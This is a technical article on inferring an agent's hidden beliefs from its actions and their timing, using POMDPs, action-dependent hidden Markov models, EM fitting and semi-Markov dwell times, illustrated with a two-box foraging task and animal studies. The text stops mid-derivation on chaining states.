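# Inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices and timing with hidden-state models

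## Beliefs, hidden states and what an observer can see

Animals, people and machines often have to act without seeing everything that affects the outcome. Their actions then depend on their beliefs about what is likely, which an observer cannot see. Researchers in neuroscience, statistics and artificial intelligence have looked for ways to infer these beliefs from records of what an agent did, what it saw, and when. One of their tools is the hidden-state model, a statistical model in which an unrecorded variable changes over time and determines the probabilities of the recorded data.

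### The two-box task

A simple foraging task shows most of the difficulty of inferring beliefs from behavior. Two feeding boxes stand apart, each with a lever. Food appears in a box after a random delay and stays there until the forager presses the lever. Pressing at a full box releases the food and starts a new delay, while pressing at an empty box yields nothing. Pressing and moving between the boxes both take effort. *Belief dynamics extraction* (Kumar, Wu, Pitkow and Schrater, 2019) used this task to test a hidden-state model on a simulated forager and on macaques, with mean delays of 10 or 30 seconds for the macaques.

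The forager cannot see whether a box holds food, but it can work out how likely that is. The delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that food is as likely to arrive in the next second after a long wait as after a short one. For a box with a mean delay of 10 seconds, the probability that food is present t seconds after the last press is

P(food) = 1 − exp(−t/10)

This gives 0.39 at 5 seconds, 0.63 at 10 seconds and 0.86 at 20 seconds. For a box with a mean of 30 seconds, the values at the same times are 0.15, 0.28 and 0.49.

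An empty press returns the probability to zero. The forager now knows that the box held nothing, and because the delay is exponential, the time already spent waiting doesn't change how much longer the food is likely to take. (If the delays clustered tightly around 10 seconds and the timer kept running through an empty press, a forager that found nothing at 9 seconds would have good reason to try again at 11.) A successful press also returns the probability to zero, since the food is gone. So a forager that knows the mean delay needs to track only the time since the last press for each box. Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024), in *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, sorted 8,862 presses by two monkeys into bins according to the wait before each press. The average wait in a bin correlated at 0.92 with the fraction of presses that produced food,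 almost as well as the true probability of food did (0.93). Alefantis, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, added a cue that the plain task lacks, a deliberately noisy display whose colour indicated the probability.

Whether a press is worthwhile depends on the effort involved as well as the probability of food. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) gives a simulated forager 1 for a food reward, −0.3 for a press and −0.4 for a walk from one box to the other. In that paper's task, food can also vanish and a coloured cue hints at its presence, but the same values can be used here. At the 10-second box, a press made before about 3.6 seconds loses on average, while a press at 5 seconds gains 0.09 and one at 10 seconds gains 0.33. If the forager has left the 30-second box alone for half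 a minute, the probability of food there is 0.63, but the average return after the walk and the press is −0.07. A forager that counted only the next press would stay where it is, but one that planned further ahead might still go. Working out which is better requires a theory of planning under uncertainty.

### Beliefs and how they change

A belief, in the theoretical sense, is the agent's probability distribution over the parts of the world it cannot see, given what it has observed and done. For one box, it is a single number, the probability of food. For two independent boxes, it is a pair of probabilities, such as 0.39 and 0.63.

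An agent needs to track how likely each hidden state is, because a single best guess, though simpler to store, discards too much information. At the 10-second box, the best guess switches from "empty" to "full" at about 7 seconds and then stays the same, but a press fails half the time at 7 seconds and only 14% of the time at 20 seconds. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) argues more generally that an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account, if only because a lost agent may do better to look for a landmark than to keep going.

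Their paper is a standard source for the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a decision problem in which the agent receives only partial evidence about the state of the world. Six ingredients define it:

POMDP = (Z, A, T, R, Ω, O)

Z is the set of world states (here, which boxes are full and where the forager stands), and A is the set of actions. T(z′ | z, a) is the probability that the world moves from state z to state z′ after action a, and R(z, a) is the expected immediate reward. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(o | z′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state z′.

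When the agent acts and then observes something, Bayes' rule turns its old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(z′) = O(o | z′, a) × [sum over z of T(z′ | z, a) b(z)] ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum in brackets updates the old belief for any changes that the action and the passage of time may have caused. The factor O then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. While the forager waits beside a 10-second box, it learns nothing new, so only the sum changes its belief. An empty box fills with probability 0.095 each second, so a belief that the box is full starts at zero and rises to 0.095, 0.181, 0.259 and so on along the exponential curve. When the forager presses and finds the box empty, the observation rules out the full state and the belief drops to zero.

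Kaelbling and her co-authors give an example in which both parts of the formula affect the result. A robot is in a row of four cells that look alike except for the third, the goal. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall stops the robot at either end. The robot begins with equal belief in the three non-goal cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs in cells one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is in cell four, although it has seen nothing distinctive, because its own actions and the absence of the goal are evidence of its position.

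### Acting on a belief

A correctly computed belief has a convenient property. It is a sufficient statistic for the agent's history, meaning that no further detail about past actions and observations would improve the agent's estimate of the present state. The agent can therefore forget the history and keep the belief. This allows a rewriting of the POMDP in which the current belief plays the role of the state. The result is the belief MDP, and its central formula describes how one belief leads to the next:

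bₜ₊₁ = f(bₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here f is the Bayesian update above. Rewards are averaged over the hidden states according to the belief, so with a press cost of 0.3 the expected reward for pressing at belief b is b − 0.3. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that the world is in a good state. They answer that the agent's model of the world is correct in their setting, so its beliefs match the true probabilities.

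A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in a belief MDP it reads

π(a | b) = the probability of taking action a when the belief is b

The best policy maximizes expected long-run reward, with later rewards discounted. Finding it exactly is hard because beliefs vary continuously. Wu and colleagues therefore divide beliefs into a limited number of bins. They doubt that an animal divides its beliefs more finely, since 70% and 80% confidence are difficult to tell apart.

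Real foragers may also be wrong about the boxes. An agent's internal model is its own set of assumptions about how the world works. Wu and colleagues write θ for the parameters the agent assumes and φ for the true ones, and it is θ that drives the belief:

bₜ₊₁ = f(bₜ, aₜ, oₜ; θ), where θ may differ from φ

Suppose a forager believes that the mean delay at a box is 20 seconds, when it is actually 10. Ten seconds after a press, the forager believes the probability of food is 0.39, but the true probability is 0.63. It will probably wait longer than it should, although its behavior is sensible given what it believes. An experimenter with a stopwatch can calculate the true probability of food at every moment and still not know what the forager believes.

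### The hidden Markov model

The simplest hidden-state model that an observer might fit to such a forager is the hidden Markov model, or HMM. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, set out its basic form. At each time step the process is in one of K latent states, which the observer never sees. A transition matrix Γ governs how the latent state moves:

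γᵢⱼ = Pr(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i)

The next state depends on the present state and on nothing earlier. Each state also has its own emission probabilities, which say how likely each recorded event is while the process is in that state:

eᵢ(x) = Pr(xₜ = x | sₜ = i)

Given the current state, the recorded event is independent of all earlier states and events.

To judge a set of parameters, the observer computes their likelihood, the probability they give to the whole record x₁, …, xₙ. Any path through the latent states could have produced the record, so the likelihood adds up the probabilities of all the paths. There are Kⁿ of them, far too many to list. Zucchini and MacDonald (2009), in *A model for animal behaviour which incorporates feedback*, show how a chain of matrix products gives the same total with an effort that grows only in proportion to n. For a plain HMM the chain is

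L = δ P(x₁) Γ P(x₂) Γ … Γ P(xₙ) 1

where δ is the row of starting probabilities, P(x) is a diagonal matrix of the emission probabilities for event x, and the final 1 is a column of ones. Fitting the model means searching for the δ, Γ and emission probabilities that make L large.

As an example of the calculation, suppose there are two latent states, equally likely at the start. The forager presses with probability 0.1 in state 1 and 0.7 in state 2. State 1 persists with probability 0.8 and state 2 with probability 0.6. Over three steps, the observer records no press, no press, and then a press.

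- After the first step the running products for the two states are 0.45 and 0.15.
- After the second they are 0.378 and 0.054, so the observer gives state 2 a probability of only 0.125.
- After the press they are 0.0324 and 0.0756. The likelihood of the record is their sum, 0.108, and the probability of state 2 has jumped to 0.7.

### Two inferences that look alike

Like the forager, the observer in that example carries the old probabilities forward, weights them by the new evidence and rescales them. But the observer's 0.7 is the probability that the forager was in a particular latent state, not the forager's own belief about food in a box. Fitting the model doesn't establish what that state is. It could correspond to a high belief that food is waiting, but it could equally be hunger or a habit of pressing in bursts.

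Even when latent states do stand for beliefs, the observer ends up with probabilities about probabilities, for example a 70% chance that the forager's belief lay above one half. The two parties also work from different stretches of the record:

Forager: bₜ(z) = P(zₜ = z | observations up to t, its own earlier actions)

Observer: P(sₜ = i | all recorded actions and observations, before and after t)

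The observer can use a press at second 12 to infer something about the forager's state at second 11, but the forager did not have that evidence at second 11.

Several research groups have built this separation into their methods. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, distinguish a subject's perceptual model, which represents the hidden state of affairs, from the response model that predicts what the subject will do. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, use separate models for the task, the agent and the data, and spell out who has access to which variables. Applied to the two boxes, the division looks like this:

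| | Forager | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Food waiting in a box | Hidden until a press | Usually known, since the equipment controls it |
| Actions and their times | Known | Recorded |
| Outcome of each press | Known | Recorded |
| Belief and internal model | Available to the forager | Private |

Some of these entries rest on assumptions. Wu and colleagues assume that the experimenter sees the same evidence as the agent, which is reasonable if most of the uncertainty comes from the world rather than from noise in the animal's senses. Ostwald and colleagues add that a recorded action may not match the decision behind it. A monkey may press by mistake, and their data model includes a probability for such errors. The times in the second row give the order of events, and in this task the length of a wait is also evidence about the belief.

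The experimenter doesn't need to know about the hidden food. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (Nicoletti and Celani, 2026) infers an agent's internal states from its actions and observations alone, without modelling the environment. One simulated agent in the paper adds up the digits it receives and chooses between two actions according to whether the total is even or odd. The fitted model reproduces its behaviour exactly with three states: a starting state and one for each action. The model doesn't include the running total, because only its parity affected what the agent did. Similarly, if a forager acts the same way with a belief of 0.80 as with a belief of 0.85, and continues to act the same way afterwards, an observer can't tell the two beliefs apart from its choices. The approach also applies to language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*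 (2026), an observer infers a model's latent belief from its responses to some instructions and uses that belief to predict its response to another.

### Hungry locusts and the missing feedback

Researchers were fitting HMMs to animal behaviour well before anyone used them to look for beliefs. Macdonald and Raubenheimer (1995), in *Hidden Markov Models and Animal Behaviour*, applied them to the movements of locusts after feeding and interpreted the latent states as motivational states such as hunger. A latent state suited this purpose because it need not match a single behaviour. A hungry animal mostly feeds, but it also grooms, drinks and walks about. However, feeding also reduces hunger, and a plain HMM does not let the recorded behaviour affect the latent state. Zucchini, Raubenheimer and MacDonald (2008), in *Modeling Time Series of Animal Behavior by Means of a Latent‐State Model*, added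 this feedback. In their model, each minute of feeding raises a "nutrient level" that otherwise decays, and this level alters the transition probabilities. They fitted the model to seven caterpillars and found in every one, as expected, that the chance of remaining in the state labelled "hungry" fell as the nutrient level rose. Zucchini and MacDonald caution that "hungry" and "sated" are artefacts of the model and may not match the ordinary meaning of the words.

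In the two-box task, one press drops the belief about a box to zero, while another second of waiting raises it slightly. A plain HMM has a single transition matrix Γ, so from a given latent state, the chance of moving to an "empty box" state is the same whether the forager has just pressed or just waited. For its latent states to follow beliefs, a model needs transition probabilities that depend on the action.

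## A hidden-state model in which actions change the state

In *Belief dynamics extraction*, Kumar and Pitkow and their co-authors replace the single transition matrix with a set of matrices, one for each action. The chance of moving from latent state i to latent state j then depends on what the forager has just done:

γᵢⱼ(a) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i, aₜ = a)

This is an action-dependent hidden-state model. A cut-down foraging task, with one box and time in discrete steps, shows how it works. There are two latent states, low and high, which an observer might hope to read as a low and a high belief that food is waiting. The forager presses with probability 0.1 in low and 0.8 in high, and otherwise stays where it is. Its action then determines which rows of this table apply:

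| Action and present state | Next state low | Next state high |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, from low | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Stay, from high | 0 | 1 |
| Press, from low | 1 | 0 |
| Press, from high | 1 | 0 |

A plain HMM has only one row of transition probabilities per state, so it has to average over the actions. From high, the forager presses 80% of the time, which makes the average chance of returning to low 0.8. From low, the average chance of rising is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. If an observer using these averages starts the forager in low and records two stays and then a press, the observer will expect another press at the next step with probability 0.23. The correct probability is 0.1, because the press is certain to have returned the state to low. No plain HMM with two states can reproduce this forager's pattern of presses exactly.

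A plain HMM can produce the right sequence of actions, but it needs four states: "low and about to stay", "low and about to press", "high and about to stay" and "high and about to press". The last of these can lead only to the two low states. Splitting each belief across several latent states makes the beliefs harder to recognize, and the number of states grows with the number of actions.

### The agent and the model, term by term

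Each part of the belief MDP has a counterpart in the fitted model:

| Agent | Observer's model |
|---|---|
| Belief b | Latent state s |
| Belief update f(b, a, o) | Transition matrix for action a |
| Policy π(a \| b) | Probability of each action in state s |
| Expected observations P(o \| b, a) | Probability of each observation in state s |
| Starting belief | Starting probabilities δ |

Two approximations are implicit in the second row. One is grouping beliefs into bins, as Wu and colleagues did, because a matrix needs a finite list of states. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) likewise places the beliefs of a forager with two food sources on a finite grid. Ten levels for each source would give 100 joint beliefs, and each action would have a matrix with 100 rows.

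The other approximation concerns the observation. The function f needs to know what the agent saw, but γᵢⱼ(a) depends only on the action. Averaging over what the agent might see closes the gap:

p(b′ | b, a) = sum of P(o | b, a) over the observations o for which f(b, a, o) = b′

In the plain two-box task, averaging the transition matrix over observations loses no accuracy for a press, because a press resets the belief whatever the outcome. It loses more in Wu and colleagues' version with the coloured cue, where one colour raises the belief and another lowers it after the same action. The averaged matrix therefore spreads its probability over several next states, and the observer must work out from the recorded colour which of them the agent has reached. A separate matrix for every pair of action and observation would approximate f more closely but would have many more entries to estimate.

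*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) describes an agent in similar terms. A "recognition policy" turns observations into internal states, and a "decision policy" turns internal states into actions. Either can depart from the ideal, since the agent may draw flawed conclusions from what it observes or act badly on sound ones. A hidden-state model can represent both faults. If a forager behaved as though it had learned nothing from an empty press, the fitted press matrix would leave the state high. Methods that fix the transitions by Bayes' rule can represent such behavior only if the modeler has built it into the agent's assumptions.

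The observer's matrix for each action describes how the agent's belief changes. It is easy to confuse with the matrix for the same action in the agent's own model, which describes how the world changes. A POMDP agent of the kind described in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) also has one transition matrix per action. For the 10-second box, the agent's matrix for a one-second stay contains the 0.095 chance that an empty box fills.

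### Following the state forward

With the matrices in hand, the observer computes the likelihood almost as for a plain HMM. Let xₜ be whatever the model has to predict at step t, and let eᵢ(xₜ) be its probability in state i. The forward recursion is

α₁(i) = δᵢ eᵢ(x₁)

αₜ₊₁(j) = [sum over i of αₜ(i) γᵢⱼ(aₜ)] eⱼ(xₜ₊₁)

Here αₜ(i) is the joint probability of the record up to step t and state i at that step. The only change from the plain HMM is that the matrix inside the brackets depends on the action. Summing α over all states at the final step gives the likelihood L.

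In the cut-down task, the model predicts only the action. Suppose the forager starts in the low state and its recorded actions are stay, stay, press.

- The first stay has probability 0.9 in low, so the running products are 0.9 for low and 0 for high.
- The "stay" matrix turns these into 0.72 and 0.18. The forager stays again, which has probability 0.9 in low and 0.2 in high, leaving 0.648 and 0.036.
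- The "stay" matrix applies once more and gives 0.5184 and 0.1656. Before seeing the third action, the observer therefore puts the probability of high at 0.1656 ÷ 0.684, or 0.24.
- The press multiplies the two products by 0.1 and 0.8, giving 0.0518 and 0.1325. Their sum, 0.184, is the likelihood of the sequence, and the probability of high is now 0.72.

The press is evidence that the state was high, but it also sets the state to low, so the probability of high is zero at the fourth step.

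### Is the action an input or an output?

Those two effects reflect a choice the observer makes in setting up the model. In the mid-1990s, Bengio and Frasconi's *An Input Output HMM Architecture* introduced a hidden-state model for learning to turn one sequence into another. At each step, an input alters the transition probabilities and may also alter the output probabilities. Removing the inputs leaves an ordinary HMM. Their *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models* points out that actions in a POMDP play a similar role to these inputs, since both change the transition matrix from one step to the next.

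However, an input-output HMM assigns no probability to its inputs. Its likelihood is the probability of the outputs given the inputs. *The Generalized Cascade Click Model* (2021), which relates the architecture to models of users' clicks, gives a formal definition in which the input depends on nothing else in the model.

If the observer treated the forager's actions purely as inputs, two stays would raise the probability of high to 0.36, because the state remains low through both with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The observer's estimate in the example, 0.24, is lower because a forager in the high state would probably have pressed by then, and a pure input model doesn't use that evidence. It doesn't use the press as evidence either, so the probability of high at the third step would still be 0.36. If the record contained only actions, every choice of parameters would have a likelihood of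 exactly 1, and the observer could learn nothing by fitting the model.

Adding the outcomes of the presses gives the model something to predict, but it is not the forager's behavior. The two possible likelihoods are

Action as input only: L = P(o₁, …, oₙ | a₁, …, aₙ)

Action as output too: L = P(a₁, …, aₙ, o₁, …, oₙ)

If the outcomes are the only outputs, the likelihood is higher when the latent states predict when a press will produce food, so the states track the contents of the box. If the forager mistakes a 10-second delay for a 20-second one, a model fitted only to outcomes would tend to learn states that reflect the true delay. To recover the mistaken belief, the observer needs a likelihood that also depends on how well the model predicts the forager's choices.

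When actions count as outputs, the log-likelihood is a sum of two parts:

log L = sum over t of log P(aₜ | earlier record) + sum over t of log P(oₜ | earlier record, aₜ)

Latent states can improve the fit through either part. If the record contains a few hundred presses and many thousands of positions from a video camera, most of the improvement may come from predicting the animal's position. The fitted states may then describe the animal's routes around the cage better than they describe its expectations about food.

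Kumar and Pitkow's model for the macaques used lever presses, reward deliveries and locations as observations, and staying, moving and pressing either lever as actions. A press therefore selects a transition matrix and also has to be predicted. In their equations, the action at step t selects the matrix for the next transition, and the state at step t + 1 then has to account for the observation at that step. This works as intended if a press in the observation at t + 1 is a new press. If the data file listed a press as an action at one step and repeated it as an observation at the next, the model would be predicting something already known, and the fit would look better than it was.

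An output can also drive the next transition without circularity, because each action is already in the record when the observer applies the matrix for it. Escola, Fontanini and colleagues (2011), in *Hidden Markov Models for the Stimulus-Response Relationships of Multistate Neural Systems*, modeled the electrical spikes of neurons this way, with earlier spikes able to influence both the present firing rate and the chance of changing state. They show that the forward and backward recursions keep the same form.

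*Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow, 2025) treats the choices of 37 mice as both evidence of a hidden state and an influence on it. The mice turned a wheel to report whether a pattern had appeared on the left or the right. In unmarked blocks of trials, the pattern appeared on one side with probability 0.8. Each hidden state had its own rule for turning the stimulus and other factors into a choice, and running averages of past choices, stimuli and rewards influenced the transitions between states. In every version with more than one state, this model predicted held-out choices better than one with fixed transition probabilities.

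The fitted states in that study also show why a latent state isn't necessarily a belief just because its transitions depend on actions. Past choices and stimuli predicted moves between a left-biased and a right-biased state, and the mice tended to use whichever bias suited the current block, roughly as they would if they held a belief about the block. But a run of past rewards predicted a move from engaged to disengaged states, which Mohammadi and colleagues suggest may reflect satiety. The model used the same mathematics for both kinds of transition. *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* (2025) likewise models a worm's transitions between two ways of moving as driven by sensory input, and describes the states as navigation strategies.

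### Filtering and smoothing

The forward recursion uses only the record up to the present step. Dividing αₜ(i) by the sum of the α values at that step gives the probability of state i given the past and present, an estimate known as filtering. To use the rest of the record as well, the observer runs a second recursion from the end:

βₙ(i) = 1

βₜ(i) = sum over j of γᵢⱼ(aₜ) eⱼ(xₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(j)

βₜ(i) is the probability of everything recorded after step t, given state i and the action at that step. Multiplying the two quantities and dividing by the likelihood gives the smoothed estimate, which draws on the whole record:

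Filtering: P(sₜ = i | record up to t) = αₜ(i) ÷ [sum over j of αₜ(j)]

Smoothing: P(sₜ = i | whole record) = αₜ(i) βₜ(i) ÷ L

In the example, the filtered probability of high at the second step is 0.036 ÷ 0.684, or about 0.05, because the forager has just stayed for a second time, which it would seldom do in the high state. The press at the third step raises this probability, since the chance of a press there is 0.8 if the state at the second step was high and 0.24 if it was low. The smoothed probability is therefore 0.036 × 0.8 ÷ 0.184, or 0.16, about three times the filtered value.

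Smoothing generally gives the better reconstruction of what happened. *The Geometry of Locomotive Behavioral States in C. elegans* gives a simple case. A "dwelling" worm moves most of the time but sometimes pauses, while a "quiescent" worm stays still almost continuously. An observer can't tell which state the worm is in from a single motionless instant, but usually can from the moments before and after it.

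An observer predicting a choice can't use that choice or anything after it. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* inferred a mouse's state on each test trial from the preceding trials and the transition matrix, and then predicted its choice. For one example mouse, a four-state model predicted 78% of choices correctly, compared with 70% for a single-state model. Smoothed states would have been inferred partly from the choices they were used to predict.

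The same problem can arise when researchers compare latent states with beliefs or brain activity. An agent's belief is a filtered estimate. When Kumar and Pitkow match latent states to a simulated agent's beliefs, they define the belief using observations up to the present but estimate the latent states from the whole record. Using the whole record is a sensible way to find out which state the agent was probably in, but the resulting smoothed state also contains information about the agent's later actions. If a neuron became active one step before each press simply because it helped to prepare the movement, its activity would correlate with the smoothed probability of high, even if it had nothing to do with beliefs about food. Repeating the comparison with filtered states would remove the future press from the estimate.

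### Fitting the matrices

So far, the observer has known the probabilities in the table. In practice, the observer has to estimate them from the record. If the observer knew the states, counting would be enough to estimate the transition probabilities, but the observer uses those probabilities to infer the states. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts with a guess at the parameters, then alternates between inferring the states and re-estimating the parameters.

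In the expectation step, the forward and backward recursions give the probability that the process was in state i at one step and state j at the next:

ξₜ(i, j) = αₜ(i) γᵢⱼ(aₜ) eⱼ(xₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(j) ÷ L

In the maximization step, the observer treats these probabilities as fractional counts. The new estimate for each action uses only the steps at which the agent took that action:

new γᵢⱼ(a) = [sum of ξₜ(i, j) over steps with aₜ = a] ÷ [sum of P(sₜ = i | whole record) over the same steps]

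Bengio and Frasconi derive an update of this form for inputs with a limited number of values, using one table of transition probabilities per value. The updates for the output probabilities also use fractional counts.

A single round of EM on the three-step record shows the procedure at work. The forager was certainly in low at the first stay and had a probability of 0.84 of being in low at the second, so the expected number of stays in low is 1.84. The probability of a rise from low to high is 0.16 after the first stay and 0.56 after the second, a total of 0.72. The new estimate of the chance of rising after a stay is 0.72 ÷ 1.84, or 0.39, up from 0.2. The press probabilities change from 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.13 and 0.82, and the likelihood of the record increases from 0.184 to 0.234. The "press" matrix stays as it was, since no step follows the press. (Three steps are of course far too few for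 a real fit.)

The last point matters in larger data sets as well. The observer learns what a press does only from the steps that follow presses, which may be a small fraction of the record. A model with ten states has 90 free transition probabilities if it uses one matrix, and 270 if it uses three. Mohammadi and colleagues economize by giving each pair of states a baseline and each destination a set of weights w:

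γᵢⱼ at trial t is proportional to exp(Bᵢⱼ + wⱼ · uₜ)

where uₜ holds the past choices, rewards and other inputs. An input then makes a given destination more or less attractive from every starting state alike. They checked this assumption and found that transitions into a given state did not differ significantly according to the state before. It would suit a press that always resets the belief about a box, but an action whose effect depended strongly on the present belief would need more freedom.

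After each round, the observer repeats both steps with the new parameters. Kumar and Pitkow stop when the log-likelihood of held-out data changes by no more than a small tolerance. Their continuous-time version also redraws the possible times of state changes between rounds. Once the parameters have settled, the observer uses them to infer the states. Pan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators*, describe fitting the parameters and then inferring the states as the traditional practice. They propose training a neural network on simulated data to infer the latent variables directly from a record. Their network processes the record in both directions, so its estimates also use later data.

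### Local maxima and restarts

A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but as Escola and colleagues note, the procedure can still get stuck at a local maximum. There, no small change to the parameters improves the fit, although a quite different set would fit better.

Bengio and Frasconi measured how often this happens on seven small problems. In each, the model read strings of zeros and ones and had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting them. For each model size, they started the fitting from 20 random sets of parameters. On three of the rules, only 10% to 15% of the starts led to a model that classified all the training strings correctly, so a researcher who tried a single start would probably have concluded that the model couldn't learn the rule. On four of the seven rules, every model that did so also classified all strings of up to 12 symbols correctly.

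The usual remedy is to run the fit from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Mohammadi and colleagues used 50 starting points. For each one, they gave every state the parameters of a one-state model plus random noise. Without the noise, the states would start out identical, receive the same updates and never separate. Their repeated fits agreed, which they took as a sign that they had found the global maximum. This is good evidence but not proof, since many starting points can lead to the same local maximum.

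Bengio and Frasconi found in other experiments that ruling out some transitions in advance can also help. This is easy with EM because a transition probability that starts at zero has an expected count of zero, so it stays at zero. An experimenter who was sure that waiting never lowers the forager's belief could set the corresponding entries to zero. But the animal may not share the experimenter's view of the task, and the restricted model could not reveal the difference.

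Hidden-state models also have difficulty with long memories. In the two-box task, a forager at one box may need to remember for half a minute how it left the other. If a latent state carries that information and persists with probability 0.95 each second, it has only a 21% chance of lasting 30 seconds. Bengio and Frasconi prove that such fading is typical of hidden-state models and that it also hampers learning, because evidence late in the record has little effect on estimates of much earlier states. The problem is less severe when the transition probabilities are close to 0 or 1. This is encouraging for the study of beliefs, because an agent's present belief, action and observation exactly determine its next belief. It is also a reason to include the relevant observation in the transition, since averaging over observations makes the transition random again.

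### States without names

Even a perfect fit does not determine which latent state represents which belief. If the observer swaps "low" and "high" throughout the example, exchanging the rows and columns of both matrices along with the press probabilities, every possible record keeps the same likelihood. Five states can be renumbered in 120 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. State 4 also need not represent a stronger belief than state 3, whereas a belief of 0.8 is always stronger than one of 0.6.

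State numbers are arbitrary, which makes fits harder to compare. State 2 from one random start may correspond to state 5 from another, and two animals with the same strategy may appear to have different transition matrices. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore first fitted one model to the pooled data from all 37 mice. They then used its parameters as the starting point for each mouse's own model, so that a given number referred to a similar state in every animal. The researchers chose the names "engaged" and "biased" by looking at how strongly the stimulus influenced choices in each state.

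## What the timing of actions adds

Suppose a forager at the 10-second box presses whenever its belief that food is waiting passes 0.7. This takes about 12 seconds, so the forager waits that long, presses, and starts again. A list of its actions without their times would be little more than a string of presses, so most of the evidence about its belief comes from how long it waits.

*Interrupting behaviour*, which models an animal sheltering from a predator, gives a general formula for how a belief drifts while no new evidence comes in. Applied to a box where food arrives at rate g and vanishes at rate v, it gives the belief after a further τ seconds as

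b(t + τ) = m + [b(t) − m] exp(−(g + v)τ), where m = g ÷ (g + v)

In the plain two-box task, food never vanishes, so m is 1 and a belief that starts at zero follows the familiar curve. If food at the 10-second box vanished at a rate of 0.05 per second, the belief would level off at 0.67 and this forager would never press.

A wait doesn't reveal the numerical value of a belief, though. A forager that mistakes the 10-second delay for a 20-second one and presses when its belief reaches 0.7 waits 24 seconds, as does a forager that knows the true delay and presses at 0.91. From the waits alone, an observer can't tell the mistaken internal model from the cautious policy. A hidden-state model avoids this problem because its states don't assign numerical values to beliefs, but it still has to reproduce the waits, which the simplest models can't do.

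### Why a single state predicts the wrong waits

If a latent state has a constant rate of leaving, its dwell times follow an exponential distribution. With a mean of 12 seconds, 34% of waits would be shorter than 5 seconds and 14% would be longer than 24. The next press would be most likely to come just after the previous one, when the forager is certain that the box is empty.

The same thing happens in discrete time. Aschermayr and Kalogeropoulos (2023) show that if a state persists with probability γ at each step, the probability of leaving it after exactly k steps is

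P(k) = γᵏ⁻¹(1 − γ)

This is the geometric distribution. With one-second steps and a mean wait of 12 seconds, γ is 0.917. A wait of one step has a probability of 0.083, and a wait of twelve steps has a probability of 0.032.

The standard deviation of the waits divided by their mean is a useful measure of the mismatch. This ratio is 1 for an exponential distribution and 0 for a forager that always waits the same time. If a forager's waits averaged 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the ratio would be 0.25. A hidden-state model can match that ratio if the state's dwell times follow a distribution less variable than an exponential, or if the process passes through several states before each press.

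### A dwell-time distribution for each state

Semi-Markov models let each latent state have its own distribution of dwell times. Aschermayr and Kalogeropoulos define a discrete-time version by adding a counter. When the process enters a state, it draws a duration from that state's distribution. The counter then falls by one at each step, and the state can change only after the counter reaches zero. Poisson and negative binomial distributions are popular choices for the duration. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 12 steps has a standard deviation of about 3.5, close to what the example needs.

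In continuous time it is easier to work with the hazard, the rate of leaving a state given how long the process has already been there. Rao and Teh, in *MCMC for continuous-time discrete-state systems*, define a semi-Markov process by its hazard functions and use the Weibull distribution as their example:

h(τ) = (k/λ)(τ/λ)ᵏ⁻¹

Here τ is the time since the process entered the state, λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the dwell times are exponential. If k is greater than 1, the hazard starts at zero and grows, so the process has a "recovery" period before it is likely to leave. A single state with a shape of about 4.5 produces a ratio of 0.25.

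Flexible dwell times have improved fits to animal data. In *Dissecting the Complexities of Learning With Infinite Hidden Markov Models*, Bruijns, Bougrova and colleagues modeled the choices of 119 mice learning to respond to a pattern on the left or right of a screen, with about 14,700 trials per mouse. They gave each latent state its own distribution of how many trials it lasted, which fitted the data better than the fixed distribution shape of a plain HMM. However, this doesn't test how a belief grows during a wait, because the durations count trials and the states describe how well a mouse was performing the task.

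The extra flexibility requires much more computation. The observer doesn't know when the current state began, so the likelihood has to account for every possible duration as well as every possible state. For 5 states and 1,000 observations, Aschermayr and Kalogeropoulos estimate that one likelihood calculation takes on the order of 25,000 operations for an HMM and 6.25 billion for a semi-Markov model with durations of up to 500 steps. They instead use a particle filter, which follows a random sample of possible histories. In their experience, half as many particles as observations were enough, which would reduce the calculation to about 500,000 operations.

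With semi-Markov states, one "waiting" state could cover the whole rise in the forager's belief from 0 to 0.7, so an observer would have to infer the belief from both the state and the time already spent in it. That works for a single box, but the forager has two to keep track of, and the clock restarts whenever the state changes. If the forager leaves the 10-second box after 8 seconds, tries the other box and returns 6 seconds later, its belief about the first box should correspond to 14 seconds, or 0.75, but a clock that started on its return would be at zero. To keep the right belief, the model needs further states that record how long the forager had been waiting when it left.

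### Chaining simple states

The alternative is to keep constant rates and put several states in a row. The forager starts in the first state after a press, moves through the others one at a time, and presses on leaving the last. Each state has an exponential dwell time, but their sum is less variable relative to its mean. If n states have equal rates, then

standard deviation ÷ mean = 1 ÷ √n

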